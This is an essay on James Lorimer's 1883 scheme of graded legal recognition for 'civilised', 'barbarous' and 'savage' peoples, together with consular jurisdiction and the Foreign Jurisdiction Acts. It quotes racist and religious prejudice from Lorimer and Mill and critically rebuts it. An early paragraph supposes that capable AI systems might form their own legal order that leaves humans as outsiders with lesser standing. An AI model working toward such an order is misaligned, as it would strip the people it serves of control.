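# Graded recognition of civilised, barbarous and savage peoples in Victorian international law

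## The law of nations in Lorimer's time

In *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883), James Lorimer, who taught law at Edinburgh, divided the peoples of the world into civilised, barbarous and savage, and gave each group a different grade of legal recognition. Civilised states were full members of the legal order that European governments kept among themselves, barbarous states were partial members, and everyone else could claim little more than humane treatment. These labels show how Lorimer and his fellow jurists ranked other peoples, and are not evidence of what those peoples were like.

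The scheme now comes up in debates about AI because it is a historical case of a society of powers that gave outsiders some standing but not full membership. If many capable AI systems came to follow rules among themselves on property, contract and force, humans could become outsiders with similarly limited standing.

### Who made the law

The law of nations was the body of rules that states considered binding in their dealings with one another, such as how to receive an ambassador, when a treaty lapses, and what a warship may do to a neutral merchant ship. By the 1880s "international law" was the more common name. It had no parliament and no police. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian field marshal, pressed this point in a letter to the jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli about a manual on the laws of war that a group of international lawyers had adopted at Oxford in 1880. Lorimer conceded the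 point, but he thought custom supplied part of what was missing, since governments, like individuals, feel shame and vanity and dislike behaving differently from others.

Governments made much of this law by acting in a regular way and defending what they did in dispatches. They also made it by treaty. Some treaties settled a single fact, such as a boundary, others laid down a rule for the parties, as extradition treaties did, and a few, such as those condemning the slave trade, purported to declare the law for everyone. Courts made a smaller contribution, as when a prize court decided whether a navy had lawfully captured a neutral's ship or cargo. Because there was no code, ministers and practising lawyers relied on treatises, whose writers collected the precedents and stated the rules those precedents supported. A professor's book therefore counted for more in this field than in contract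 law.

The Black Sea dispute cast doubt on how firmly the law of nations held. In 1856, after the Crimean War, the powers meeting at Paris neutralised the Black Sea, to Russia's disadvantage. In 1870, while a German army was besieging Paris, Russia announced that it would no longer comply. The powers met in London the next year and agreed that no state may free itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. They then released Russia from the neutralisation. Lorimer commented that only a threat of war from Russia, with Germany known to support it, could have moved France or England.

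A state's municipal law was its internal law, public and private, as opposed to the law between states. It included, for example, the rules for transferring land in Scotland. A foreigner normally came under the municipal law and courts of the country he was in. The main exception was consular jurisdiction, the power of a foreign state's consuls or courts to try cases involving its subjects on another state's soil. If one British merchant in Constantinople sued another over a debt, a British consular court heard the case instead of an Ottoman judge.

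A protectorate was a territory that kept its own ruler while another state controlled its foreign relations and often much else. The princely states of India fit this description. Sir Travers Twiss, an Oxford law professor writing in 1861, observed that each acknowledged British supremacy and none had dealings with the others or with any foreign power.

### Why recognition decided who could use it

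Recognition is one state's acknowledgement that another community holds rights and duties under the law of nations. A recognised government could make treaties, send envoys to complain when the other side broke them, and expect foreign courts to respect its own courts' decisions. Without recognition, a government might have nowhere to bring even an excellent case.

For most of the century the question of recognition arose over breakaway provinces. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* follows the British discussion from 1824, when Sir James Mackintosh spoke in Parliament in support of a petition from London merchants who wanted to trade with the new republics of Spanish America. The doctrine that grew out of his speech was similarly practical. Robert Phillimore, whose treatise of the 1850s was the first in Britain to cover the subject systematically,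 distinguished "virtual" recognition, in which a state accepts the newcomer's trading flag and appoints consuls to its ports, from "formal" recognition, in which it sends ambassadors and signs treaties. Recognition therefore already came in steps, but a republic was expected to complete them and become a full member.

W. E. Hall's textbook of 1880, which other lawyers cited for decades, gave the tidiest statement of the doctrine of recognition. Hall held that a politically organised community has a right to enter the family of states as soon as it shows the marks of a state, such as exclusive control of its territory and a prospect of lasting. But he also held that its life as a state begins only when others recognise it, and that each existing state may judge for itself whether the marks are there. This exposed a difficulty in the doctrine, because the community's right to enter depended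 on the judgment of the existing members.

Lorimer was franker about this than most. He distinguished three senses in which a law of nations exists. In the first, it exists as a fact, whether or not anyone knows it. The second covers the part known to all human beings, which is enforceable "even upon barbarous and semi-barbarous communities", by each other or by more advanced ones. The third is the law presumed known to communities that accept each other as states, by criteria "mutually determined by themselves", and those communities may enforce it on one another. He reserved the name of positive international law for the third. He lists who may enforce the second, the common law of humanity, on a barbarous community, but does not mention a barbarous community enforcing it on a European one.

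By then the Ottoman Empire was a harder case for the doctrine of recognition than Peru or Belgium had been. The powers had admitted it to the advantages of "the Public Law of Europe" at Paris in 1856, and lawyers disagreed about what that meant. Phillimore and Twiss discussed the admission under the nature of states and did not revise their accounts of recognition. Hall briefly mentioned the entry of newly "civilised" states as a rare event. Lorimer thought admitting the Ottomans was a blunder, and he built his whole system around the question it raised. He called recognition the fundamental doctrine of international law, the one that made it a science.

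### Lorimer's life and outlook

Lorimer (1818–1890) came from Perthshire. According to Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, in *James Lorimer*, a memoir for the centenary of the Institute of International Law, he studied at Edinburgh under the philosopher Sir William Hamilton, then went to Geneva, Berlin and Bonn, where he studied zoology and chemistry as well as Roman law. He later claimed to have learnt more law from the chemists than from the jurists. He joined the Scottish bar in 1845, had little success, and turned to writing for the reviews. In 1862 Edinburgh's Regius chair of Public Law and the Law of Nature and Nations, which dated from 1707 and had been vacant for thirty years, was revived for him, and he held it until he died.

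In 1873 Lorimer helped to found the Institute of International Law, a private body of jurists, mostly European, who hoped to state and improve the law without waiting for diplomats. The Institute later produced the Oxford manual. Lorimer dedicated his treatise to its members, two of whom, John Westlake and Ernest Nys, helped him correct the proofs. His standing at home is harder to judge. *James Lorimer and the Character of Sovereigns* (Simpson, 2016) quotes two assessments that may both be accurate. An obituary pictured him "haranguing benches barely vitalised" year after year, while a Scottish judge, half a century later, called him the only Scottish jurist of his century with a truly European reputation.

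Unlike most of his colleagues, Lorimer was a natural lawyer. They looked for the law in what states did and what they had agreed to. He defined the law of nations as "the law of nature realised in the relations of separate nations". On this view, legislators and treaty-makers discover and declare law, and if they get it wrong, what they enact is not properly law. Custom is good evidence of the law, just as a beaten path to church or market is usually the right way there. Treaties are much weaker evidence, because the consent behind them may come from "violence or selfishness on the one side, and fear or stupidity on the other".

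Lorimer was scathing about Henry Wheaton, the American author of a standard textbook, for recording conflicting lines of policy without testing them against an absolute standard. Fitzmaurice thinks this unfair, and he seems to be right. Wheaton was trying to state what the rules were, and a rule that states accept is in force whether or not anyone has proved it just. Fitzmaurice also sees that anyone can assert an absolute standard, but no one can derive it except from a still higher one. Appealing to such a standard therefore opens the way to endless dispute, and in practice each jurist would apply the standard he already held.

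Lorimer believed that inequality is natural, unlike the many natural lawyers who have argued for equal rights for all. In the 1860s he had argued, against John Stuart Mill among others, that a parliament should represent citizens in proportion to their real worth, because "human inequality is a fact of nature". *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* shows that he applied the same reasoning to states in the 1870s. He considered the equality of states a fiction that writers repeated and custom had always rejected. Simpson suggests that chemistry may have influenced Lorimer here too, in an urge to draw up "a sort of periodic table of states".

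Lorimer held some views that a modern reader would not call reactionary. He wanted votes for women and better housing for workers, and he drew up a plan for a European congress with an international court. In the treatise he wondered whether nations ought to be measured by their own ideals instead of by Europe's. But earlier in the same volume, he lists slavery among the bad customs that violate natural law, then adds that it might be allowed, under strict regulation, as "an educational institution" for what he called the inferior races.

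### Where the labels came from

The distinction between savage and barbarous peoples predates Lorimer. Montesquieu drew it in *The Spirit of the Laws* in 1748, using "savages" for small scattered groups, mostly hunters, that could not unite, and "barbarians" for small nations, mostly herders, that could. Scottish writers turned the distinction into a sequence of historical stages. Adam Smith, lecturing at Glasgow in the early 1760s, described four stages of society (hunting, herding, farming and commerce), each with its own law of property. In his account, hunters own little and need few rules, but once some people have herds and others have none, there is something to steal and a reason to have a government. Adam Ferguson, who taught at Edinburgh a century before Lorimer, also used property to distinguish the two conditions. For him, the savage does not yet know property, while the barbarian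 cares about it a great deal but has no laws to secure it.

The connection with Lorimer is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. Simpson finds hardly any Smith or Hume in him, but does find the outlook of Lord Kames, a judge who wrote on the history of law, and of the historian William Robertson. They held that human nature is the same everywhere, while peoples stand at different points in their development. Lorimer took this for granted but made two changes. Smith used stages of development to explain why a people had the laws it had, and left open what a foreign government owed that people. Lorimer attached a legal grade to the stage. He also said that the differences between peoples might come from "peculiarities of race" as well as from stages of development, and did not settle which. A people can outgrow a stage, but if the difference is one of race, it is much less clear that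 they can outgrow it.

John Stuart Mill had already moved from a theory of history to a denial of rights in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), an essay on when one state may interfere in another's affairs. He had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, until 1858, and wrote with British India and French Algeria in mind. He argued that civilised countries should, with some exceptions, leave each other alone, but he confined this rule to "members of an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe". He excluded barbarians first because ordinary international rules depend on reciprocity, and he thought barbarians could not be relied on to reciprocate. His second reason was that foreign rule might be good for them. He conceded that the Romans were not especially scrupulous conquerors, but asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off outside the empire.

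Mill concluded, in the passage also printed separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to whatever treatment would soonest fit them to become one. In Mill's view, a civilised government could still seriously wrong them, but it would be breaching "the universal rules of morality between man and man" rather than the law of nations.

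Mill's first reason, that reciprocity was hopeless, is factually doubtful. European governments had been signing treaties with the Ottoman sultan and with African kingdoms for generations, which is hard to explain if they could expect nothing in return. Phillimore, writing five years before Mill, had read the African treaties as proof of legal relations between the parties. Mill's second reason would justify almost any conquest if the conqueror had a high enough opinion of himself.

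Still, the argument had wide appeal. Mill was a utilitarian and the leading liberal of his day, while Lorimer rejected both utilitarianism and political equality, yet they largely agreed on this subject. Like Mill, Lorimer made reciprocity the test of membership and thought that outsiders were owed some kind of tutelage. The main difference is that Mill divided peoples into two groups and Lorimer into three, which left a middle group for states like Turkey, China and Japan, with whom European governments dealt every day. Mill also never said who should decide when a people had become fit to be a nation, and the obvious candidate was the government already ruling it.

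## The three grades and the test for entering them

Lorimer pictured his three groups as "concentric zones or spheres", with civilised peoples at the centre and savage peoples on the outside. States in the inner zone had plenary recognition and generally accepted each other's laws and courts. Those in the middle had partial recognition. They could make treaties and exchange envoys, but the inner states did not trust the middle zone's laws and courts with foreigners. Peoples in the outer zone had only natural recognition, which meant they counted as human but not as states.

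He gave plenary recognition to the existing states of Europe and to the American states that had won their independence from them. He also gave it to Europe's colonies, but only "in so far as these are peopled by persons of European birth or descent". He placed Turkey, Persia and the other separate states of Central Asia, China, Siam and Japan in the middle zone, and gave the rest of mankind natural recognition.

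The proviso about colonies shows how much descent mattered to him. A Perthshire farmer who settled in Natal stayed in the inner zone, while his Zulu neighbour was in the outer one. Political organisation cannot explain the difference, because both men lived under the same colonial government.

The grades were nested, so a fully recognised state also had everything that went with the two lower grades. Natural recognition covered everyone, since Belgians are human beings as well as citizens of Belgium. Lorimer thought international lawyers dealt directly only with fully recognised states. But he regarded the gradual widening of recognition as legal progress, so lawyers also had to work out when an outsider had earned more of it. He thought this question might arise for Japan if it kept progressing at the same rate for another twenty years.

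### What full members gave each other

Lorimer defined plenary recognition as one state's formal declaration that it had examined another and found it capable of performing a state's duties. He held that a state able to perform the duties was entitled to the rights, so he objected to writers who called recognition a courtesy. If governments could withhold it as they pleased, he said, the law would depend on "mere human caprice".

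Two states that had fully recognised each other exchanged ambassadors and consuls. An ambassador who kept within his commission bound his country to the agreements he made, whichever branch of government had appointed him. Each state entrusted its citizens to the other and generally accepted the other's municipal law and the decisions of its civil and criminal courts. But no free state trusted another's judgment entirely. A divorce granted in Germany, for instance, would not end a marriage contracted in France.

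Full members also owed each other non-interference, which he called the primary duty of separate communities. This duty applied even when a neighbour seemed to be governing itself irrationally, as long as the neighbour respected other people's rights. He extended the principle to trade, where he considered a treaty that favoured one nation over another equally near to be a wrong, and in some circumstances a possible ground for war. Finally, full members were to help each other, through the joint diplomacy of the great powers in peacetime and through alliances in war.

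Membership was not fully secure. As Fitzmaurice points out, Lorimer's second volume of the treatise allowed one state to attack another if its own full development absolutely required it and the gain in liberty outweighed the victim's loss. Lorimer was also untroubled by the idea of a progressive state absorbing a "retrogressive" one, though he insisted that an attacker must spare non-combatants and their homes. Fitzmaurice asks whether anyone can measure gains and losses of liberty in this way, and the government most likely to try is the one planning the attack.

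### How he ranked the full members

Lorimer did not consider full members equal to one another either. He wrote that they "differ in powers, and consequently in rights", and that each could claim recognition in proportion to its power. He argued that treating Montenegro as the equal of Austria or Russia, as the textbooks did, would imply that one Montenegrin was a match for 150 Austrians or 350 Russians.

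He also saw merit in small countries, which he thought paid more attention to the outside world than large ones and produced more thought relative to their population. He doubted whether London was worth as much as Switzerland, though it had nearly a million more inhabitants.

Lorimer accepted that all states are equally entitled to assert whatever rights they have, but he rejected the German jurist Johann Ludwig Klüber's view that the rights themselves are equal. Klüber held that a state has its rights because it is a state, so that its population, wealth or armed strength cannot alter them. Lorimer replied that a thousand is not equal to a million. Klüber had not claimed that it was, so the reply works only if rights grow with power, and whether they do depends on the right in question. There is a fair case for giving a large country more votes than a small one in a common assembly, but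 it is much harder to see why the large country should have a stronger right not to be invaded.

Lorimer's practical complaint was better. Before the congress at Münster, which ended the Thirty Years' War, diplomats spent six years quarrelling over formalities, and the congress then sat for five years without taking a vote. Small states had influence only when they sided with a great power or threatened to change sides. At Vienna in 1815 a commission tried to sort the powers into three classes, but doubts arose, especially about the great republics, and the delegates settled for ranking the diplomats of crowned heads. Lorimer preferred the way shareholders run a company. They argue, then vote according to the money each has put in, and so get "the verdict of battle without going to war".

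He proposed to weigh states in the same way, by their size, quality, form and government. He thought size alone was a poor guide because China would rank first on area and population combined.

He judged a people's quality mainly by its wealth, which he took as evidence of industry, frugality, energy and "martial spirit". He would have liked to count education directly, but wealth was easier to measure. He gave more weight to growing wealth than to inherited wealth, just as he thought a barrister who had earned £100,000 had shown more character than a man who had inherited it.

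But a country may also be rich because it has coal, good harbours or an empire. Lorimer said that India added little to Britain's rank beyond what it contributed to British wealth. Under his method, money from India therefore counted as evidence of the moral and intellectual qualities of the British.

He used "form" to mean a state's ability to act as one person. A business partner wants to know that a company's capital exists and that the shareholders cannot withdraw it, and a foreign government wants the same assurance about a state's power. He therefore ranked a single state above a federation, whose parts might pursue different aims. He thought Ireland weakened his own country, Britain, so much that one might almost subtract Ireland from the total, and he would not count India's area and population as British.

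He then put governments in order:

1. Constitutional monarchies that represent the whole population, giving each person weight according to his supposed worth.
2. Constitutional republics, preferably with a single president who serves a long term.
3. Constitutional states that represent only part of the people.
4. States without a constitution, where the general will shows itself only through the structure of society.
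5. States that people call despotic or democratic, which in his view could never fully be either, and which "get better as they get worse, and worse as they get better".

Lorimer put monarchies first partly because royal families marry each other. He was sure that war between Britain and Russia would have been more likely in 1876–77 if the Duke of Edinburgh had married an English duke's daughter instead of the Tsar's. But Britain did not fully qualify for his top class, since it denied the vote to all women and to many men.

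Rank was to matter most in the international government that Lorimer proposed. The last book of his second volume, "The ultimate problem of international jurisprudence", is about how to give the law of nations a legislature, a court and an executive. Fitzmaurice and Simpson both describe the plan as it appears in his collected lectures. A European congress would meet at Geneva, or possibly Brussels. Each member's votes would depend on its population and its financial and commercial assets, and it would supply money or troops in proportion to its votes. The congress would leave national questions alone, but would itself decide which questions were national. The founders of the United Nations later discussed weighted voting at San Francisco but did not adopt it.

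Lorimer made one large exception to the ranking. He thought the great powers would have to keep treating each other as equals for an indefinite period, and the finer grading would apply to lesser and newer states. He justified this by arguing that the great powers were closer to equality in fact, but they were also the states that nobody could force to accept a lower place.

Montague Bernard, an Oxford jurist, had doubted that any independent state would ever submit its interests to a vote of the others. Lorimer answered that losing litigants usually pay before the magistrate sells their goods, and that defeated ministers do not wait for soldiers to remove them. But the litigant pays because he knows the magistrate can enforce the debt. Lorimer recognised this, and said that an international legislature would need force behind it, as a school board does. Unless the great powers agreed to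 supply that force, Bernard had the stronger argument.

### Reciprocating will

To enter the inner zone, a community had to be willing and able to return the recognition it claimed. Lorimer called these requirements reciprocating will and reciprocating power. Mill had offered no procedure for finding out which communities met them, and Lorimer tried to supply one.

He began leniently, by not requiring a government to understand why nations depend on each other, since few people anywhere do. It was enough, he argued, that human beings in general accept the golden rule, which already contains the idea of giving others the recognition one wants for oneself. Reciprocating will was therefore normal in communities as in individuals, and "if not disproved must be presumed", so anyone who wished to exclude a newcomer had to prove that it lacked this will.

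He then made the presumption easy to rebut. He noted that Jews, Muslims, atheists, communists and nihilists could all be citizens in Britain, because the law ignored a man's creed until he acted on it, and could then restrain him. Since no higher authority can restrain a state in this way, he concluded that international law has to be "inquisitorial" about what a state believes, and that if a state professes a creed that rules out reciprocity, other states must take it at its word.

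The argument's first mistake is to treat the lack of a superior authority as a reason to judge a state by its creed rather than its conduct. That lack is a good reason to look carefully at how a state behaves before trusting it. A government's record of paying debts, protecting foreign merchants and keeping treaties is open to inspection, and it is better evidence of what that government will do than a theologian's reading of its scriptures.

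### The creeds he thought ruled it out

Lorimer judged a state's religion by whether it allowed that people outside it could know right from wrong. If it did, believers could accept duties towards unbelievers. If it claimed to be the only channel through which God had made his law known, everyone outside it was an outlaw, and reciprocity was impossible. He did not require a state to be Christian, although he believed that plenary recognition had so far existed only between Christian nations.

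China passed this part of the test easily. Lorimer quoted his colleague Robert Flint, who said that the Chinese classics probably contained the substance of every moral precept in the Christian scriptures. Flint added that Mencius, in the fourth century BC, had anticipated the whole moral theory of Bishop Butler, the eighteenth-century English moralist.

The remaining question was whether China's ethical system in fact worked well enough to produce the politics and law of a state. Lorimer put China in the middle zone, but in setting out the test he did not examine how its courts decided cases or how it had kept its treaties. Under his own rule about the burden of proof, he should have examined both before classifying China.

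He held that Islam and Judaism both failed the test because each claimed an exclusive revelation. This excluded Muslim states almost permanently, and he called it nonsense to treat their recognition as a question of time. He thought that even if the Ottoman government had honestly carried out the constitutional promises of 1856 and 1876, the Koran would still have separated Turkey from the outside world. He did allow that Muslims might one day accept Christian ethics without Christian doctrine, or that a greater prophet might appear, but he expected such changes to take as long as the ones Darwin described.

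This does not fit his own classification. He had placed Turkey and Persia in the zone of partial political recognition, where states make treaties and exchange envoys. Yet he ended his chapter on religion by saying that Europeans must confine their political recognition to followers of tolerant, natural religions. If a Muslim state could not reciprocate, a treaty with it would be worthless, and it should not have been in the zone of partial recognition either.

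Lorimer's evidence was also bad. He wrote that "Semitic" peoples were incapable of speculation, and that this showed, "I am told", even in their forms of speech. He said they had never produced an important political organism, although Arab caliphs had once ruled from Spain to Central Asia. He attributed the foreign policy of Benjamin Disraeli, a recent prime minister and a Christian of Jewish birth, to a supposed belief that God speaks only to Arabs, and his authority for this belief was Disraeli's novel *Tancred*. He dismissed people who did not fit his theory as exceptions, including Spinoza and a sheikh mentioned in the explorer Heinrich Barth's account of his travels to Timbuktu, so no number of individual counterexamples could have refuted it.

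Lorimer's treatment of Ireland shows a different weakness in the test. He said that the Irish church's ties to Rome would make it unsafe for England to recognise Ireland as a separate state. But he admitted the Catholic states of the Continent "without hesitation", because he thought Catholicism was dying as a system of church government and doctrine. If it was dying in France, it is not obvious why it was dangerous in Ireland. He answered that Ireland had missed the Reformation and so never acquired a national church, but the Reformation had failed in Spain too. Ireland differed from these states because it belonged to the United Kingdom, through a union that Lorimer himself said had been forced on the Irish people.

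He applied the same reasoning to political creeds. A government that claimed its own form was right for everyone, and set out to impose it, forfeited recognition. His main example was revolutionary France, whose Convention had ordered its generals to spread the revolution by force. Other governments withdrew their ambassadors, and on his account France did not rejoin the family of nations until it had a limited monarchy again. He knew of no monarchy in his own day that declared such an aim.

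This was a more sensible use of the test, because the Convention had issued an order and the French armies had acted on it. He was less careful with movements that had not yet governed a country. He wrote that if the Paris Commune of 1871 had survived, its principles would have justified Germany in refusing to make peace. He also wrote that other states would at once cease to recognise Russia if the Nihilists, its revolutionaries, ever took power.

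Lorimer also argued that the law of nations forbids communism because a communist community is not of sound mind. A court may treat a man as legally incapable if he makes a will that only a madman would make. In Lorimer's view, a community showed the same incapacity when it built its institutions on "impossible facts", by which he usually meant human equality.

This is hard to reconcile with non-interference. He distinguished meddling in another country's government from declining to trust it, and withdrawing an ambassador is milder than sending an army. But he also wrote that when a state lost its rational will, war might become "a duty as well as a right" for its neighbours. At that point, the country's choice of government was no longer its own affair. Elsewhere he suggested that the Anglo-Saxon race had a political mission to teach non-interference to the rest of mankind, which an Ottoman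 jurist might have seen as a universal creed in itself.

### Reciprocating power

The second requirement was the ability to carry out a state's duties. Lorimer compared this ability to the legal capacity that lets a person buy, sell and marry. A state had to be able to form a will of its own, give its consent and act on it. It also had to be large enough to make its influence felt but not so large that it could settle every question for itself.

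A community seeking recognition also had to be free from outside control, which excluded provinces, colonies and states under another's suzerainty. A province in revolt gained its freedom gradually, and recognition could follow in stages. Foreign governments might first acknowledge the rebels as belligerents with a right to fight, without endorsing their cause.

Lorimer could be reasonable when he looked at conduct, as he did with the American Civil War. When the United States complained that Britain had recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent in May 1861, he replied that a war was plainly going on. It was on the public record that Lincoln had called out 75,000 men in April, blockaded Southern ports a few days later and then extended the blockade, and a government cannot claim the right to stop neutral ships without admitting that it is at war. Lorimer did not ask here whether a government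 founded to protect slavery had the will to reciprocate, although he asked that question of every Muslim state.

A state also had to be free internally, so that whoever signed its treaties spoke for the nation. Lorimer thought one man could never do this. The French had repeatedly voted for Napoleon III before he made a free-trade treaty with Britain in 1860, but France repudiated it once he was gone. Lorimer thought a single class could not speak for the nation either, and he regarded the majority in an equal democracy as just another class. In theory, therefore, both autocracy and democracy were under a "permanent ban".

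In practice he lifted the ban. No autocrat governs entirely alone, and no democracy makes everyone entirely equal, so real governments might deserve recognition because they fell short of their principles. He expected such governments to get worse, but statesmen had to deal with them as they were. This humane and realistic concession allowed Russia to be recognised.

Lorimer refused to make the same allowance for Muslim states that he made for Russia. He admitted that nations are often better than their creeds, but claimed that they always go back to them in the end. If that was true, it counted against Russia as well as Turkey. If statesmen could still deal with Russia as they found it, they could have dealt with Turkey in the same way. Lorimer gave no reason for treating the two differently except the low opinion of Muslims that he was supposed to be testing.

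### Nonage, imbecility and crime

Courts presume that people can manage their own affairs, but make exceptions for children, people they judge mentally incapable, and sometimes criminals. Lorimer applied these exceptions to whole peoples, under the headings of nonage, imbecility and criminality.

Nonage meant that a people was still politically a child, with a right to guardianship, or government by others until it grew up. A court can check a child's date of birth, but age could not identify a people in its nonage, because he conceded that barbarous communities were probably as old as civilised ones. That left only the fact that a people did not live as Europeans did as evidence of its childhood.

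He divided imbecility into two kinds, one present in a people from birth and one caused later by disease or decay. A people placed in the first group faced permanent guardianship. He said that whether this condition existed was a question for physiologists and not his to discuss. In the same paragraph he described the legal equality of Black and white Americans as a case in which "law has outrun fact". He added that if power in a country passed to the race he considered inferior, the other race would lose its claim to recognition. Both statements depended on facts he had just disclaimed any knowledge of.

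For criminality, he borrowed Grotius's maxim that a band of robbers is not a state. His example was the Barbary States of North Africa, which had lived partly by raiding ships. He said that European nations had never recognised them, and that France had therefore broken no law when it conquered Algeria. The premise is wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had all made treaties with Algiers and kept consuls there. The French invasion of 1830 followed a quarrel over an insult to France's consul, whom the ruler of Algiers had struck with a fly-whisk.

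Lorimer described the conquest as discipline imposed by a bystander when there are no police. He defended the then-recent French intervention in Tunis and British intervention in Egypt, arguing that the great powers had no proper way of acting together.

He treated Russia very differently. In 1882, when he was writing, Russian Jews were being persecuted, and their government did not protect them. He said Britain could make a friendly protest, and could withdraw its ambassador without giving Russia lawful ground for war, but could not intervene as long as it recognised Russia. So a full member could fail to protect its own people and still keep its independence, while states outside the inner zone lost theirs for lesser failings.

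Simpson finds these attempts at a science of states both comic and sinister, and connects their medical vocabulary with later talk of "underdeveloped" and "failed" states. He also compares the three zones with the liberal, decent and outlaw peoples in *The Law of Peoples*, by the American philosopher John Rawls. The comparison is limited, because Rawls called a state an outlaw mainly for attacking its neighbours or violating human rights, which a government can stop doing, while Lorimer could exclude a people for its religion or its supposed race. Fitzmaurice calls graded recognition "alien to modern ideas", but still sees a link between Lorimer and later jurists who made recognition depend partly on a community's attitude and behaviour. That criterion is the part of Lorimer's test most worth keeping, though he applied it least to the peoples he excluded.

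### Who judged

Each existing state decided for itself whether a newcomer had passed. Lorimer wrote that recognition by one government did not change a community's standing with the others, and that a refusal was practically final. If a prize court wrongly condemned a ship, the owner's government could protest through its ambassador, but an unrecognised community had no ambassador to send and could dispute a refusal only by force.

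Each state decided what the requirements were as well as whether a community met them, so it could, in Lorimer's words, "twist both facts and law to the gratification of its passions or its prejudices". Hall had left the same power with existing states, but Lorimer described the danger more clearly. This power also undermined Lorimer's claim that recognition was a right, since a community seeking recognition had no court in which to assert that right.

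He hoped that science would narrow the gap. Jurists would define a state once and for all, and governments would only have to find the facts, as a jury does after the judge has explained the law. This might have worked for some of his conditions. Observers with opposite sympathies could have agreed on whether a community controlled its territory or had kept its last treaty, but not on whether its religion had an "operative ethical system" or its people were in their political childhood. These last conditions decided the hardest cases, and his account of them rested on prejudice rather than a definition.

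Governments sometimes recognised a state together, as in 1880, when several of them presented identical notes recognising Romania at the same moment. Lorimer welcomed this, and wanted an international legislature to make such decisions regularly and to revise each state's rank from time to time. This would have made rankings more consistent, since without a legislature each neighbour might rank a country differently. But the legislature would have consisted of states already admitted, with the most votes going to the strongest, so the same states would still have decided whether to admit a new community, though they would have done so jointly.

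## Partial recognition: treaties without trust in local courts

European and American governments exchanged envoys and consuls with China, Japan, Persia and Siam, as they did with each other, but they accepted each country's law only over its own citizens within its own borders. A magistrate in Fujian, for example, could sentence a Chinese farmer without any foreign government objecting, but he had no power over an Englishman who bought tea there.

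Partial recognition still benefited these states. A treaty bound Britain as well as China, so Chinese officials could cite its articles against a British consul who exceeded them. China opened a legation in London in 1877, and Lorimer noted a few years later that every state in Europe received Chinese ambassadors.

Partially recognised states had no seat in the congresses where the powers settled general questions. The only exception was Turkey, which had been admitted at Paris in 1856, and Lorimer thought its position anomalous. He described partially recognised states as midway between recognised and protected states. He wanted writers to qualify the word "recognition" with an adjective when they applied it to these states, so that nobody would confuse it with the full recognition Belgium had.

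### The Foreign Jurisdiction Act

Separate courts for foreigners, which Lorimer treated as the mark of an inferior state, began as privileges granted by strong rulers. In 1580 Sultan Murad III, then much the stronger party, granted English merchants trading privileges that included the right to have their own consul settle their quarrels. Lawyers called such grants capitulations, after the chapters into which clerks divided them. A powerful ruler could find it convenient to let foreign traders sort out their own affairs. By the nineteenth century the balance of power had changed, and European jurists read the same arrangement as evidence that Ottoman courts were unfit to try Europeans.

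Lawyers also doubted how far English law let a consul use force against a British subject outside the Queen's dominions, for example by imprisoning a British sailor in Smyrna. Parliament answered with the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1843, which Lorimer described as still the main basis of British practice. The Act let the Crown exercise any jurisdiction it had obtained in a foreign country as fully as if that jurisdiction had come from conquest or cession of territory. The Crown could therefore make law for British subjects in Constantinople or Canton by Order in Council, without going back to Parliament, as it could in a conquered colony.

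The Foreign Office made a more modest claim in 1844, when it reminded its consuls in the Ottoman Empire that their authority came from the sultan's concessions and was limited by the terms of those concessions. So English judges treated the Crown's power there as a conqueror's, although in relation to the sultan it depended on his written permission.

Parliament kept expanding the Crown's powers under this legal fiction. *The Foreign Jurisdiction Act, 1878* allowed the Queen in Council to extend a list of British statutes to any country where the 1843 Act applied. Those statutes then operated as though the country were a British colony and the Queen in Council its legislature. The *Foreign Jurisdiction Act 1890* consolidated the earlier Acts. Its preamble lists the sources of the Crown's jurisdiction as "treaty, capitulation, grant, usage, sufferance, and other lawful means". The list is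 broad, since sufferance means only that nobody had stopped the Crown from exercising jurisdiction.

The 1890 Act also covered countries where British officials saw no regular government from which the Crown could obtain jurisdiction. Its power over British subjects there came from the Act alone, whereas in China the Crown could try its subjects because the emperor had agreed to it. British statute therefore drew a line close to the one between Lorimer's middle and outer groups.

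### A debt and an assault at Foochow

Suppose that in 1880 a British merchant at Foochow (now Fuzhou), a port China had opened to foreign trade by treaty, owes a Chinese dealer 2,000 dollars for last season's tea. The dealer comes to collect, they quarrel, and the dealer accuses the merchant of hitting him.

The dealer has to go to the British consul to recover the debt. Under the 1858 Treaty of Tientsin between Britain and China, the consul first tries to arrange a settlement. If that fails, the dealer sues before the same consul, who then sits as a judge. An Order in Council of 1865, made under the 1843 Act, requires the consul to apply English law as far as local circumstances allow. The dealer can appeal to the British Supreme Court for China and Japan at Shanghai, and could go on to the Privy Council in London if the sum were larger, but no Chinese judge decides the case at any stage.

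The assault case also goes to the consul. Under the Tientsin treaty, British authorities tried and punished British subjects under British law for crimes committed in China. The consul can deal with a scuffle himself, but would send a serious charge to Shanghai, where any jury would consist of British residents.

The Chinese government can do little. If the merchant flees inland, its officers may arrest him, but they must hand him over to the nearest consul. Under an agreement signed at Chefoo in 1876, a Chinese official may watch the hearing and protest in detail if he is dissatisfied, but he cannot overrule the consul or try the merchant again. The Chinese government can then complain to the British minister in Peking, or through its own minister in London, and the British government decides whether the complaint has merit.

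The defendant's nationality determined which court heard the case and which law it applied. If the dealer had hit the merchant, a Chinese magistrate would have tried the dealer under Chinese law while a British official watched.

| Who complains | Against whom | Who hears the case | Law applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dealer | British merchant | British consul | English |
| British merchant | Chinese dealer | Chinese magistrate | Chinese |
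| British merchant | Another British merchant | British consul | English |
| British merchant | American merchant | American consul | American |
| Chinese dealer | Another Chinese dealer | Chinese magistrate | Chinese |

Consular jurisdiction could split a single dispute between two courts. If a Chinese dealer sued a foreign merchant before the consul, and the merchant replied that the dealer owed him compensation for bad tea, the merchant had to take that claim to a Chinese magistrate, even though the consul had just heard the same witnesses. Governments faced the same problem. In 1892 the Japanese warship *Chishima* sank after colliding with a British steamer in Japanese waters, and Japan had to sue the shipping company in the British court at Yokohama. The company made a counterclaim, which the Privy Council dismissed in 1895 because the British court had no jurisdiction over Japan as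 a defendant. Japan still depended on British judges to rule on its own claim for the loss of the ship.

The rule looked fair within China, since each side's defendants had their own judge, but it was one-sided because it applied only there. A Chinese merchant who owed money in Liverpool faced an English judge under English law, and no Chinese consul could hold a court there. By Lorimer's own test of reciprocity, Britain was at fault, since it claimed a right it had no intention of granting in return.

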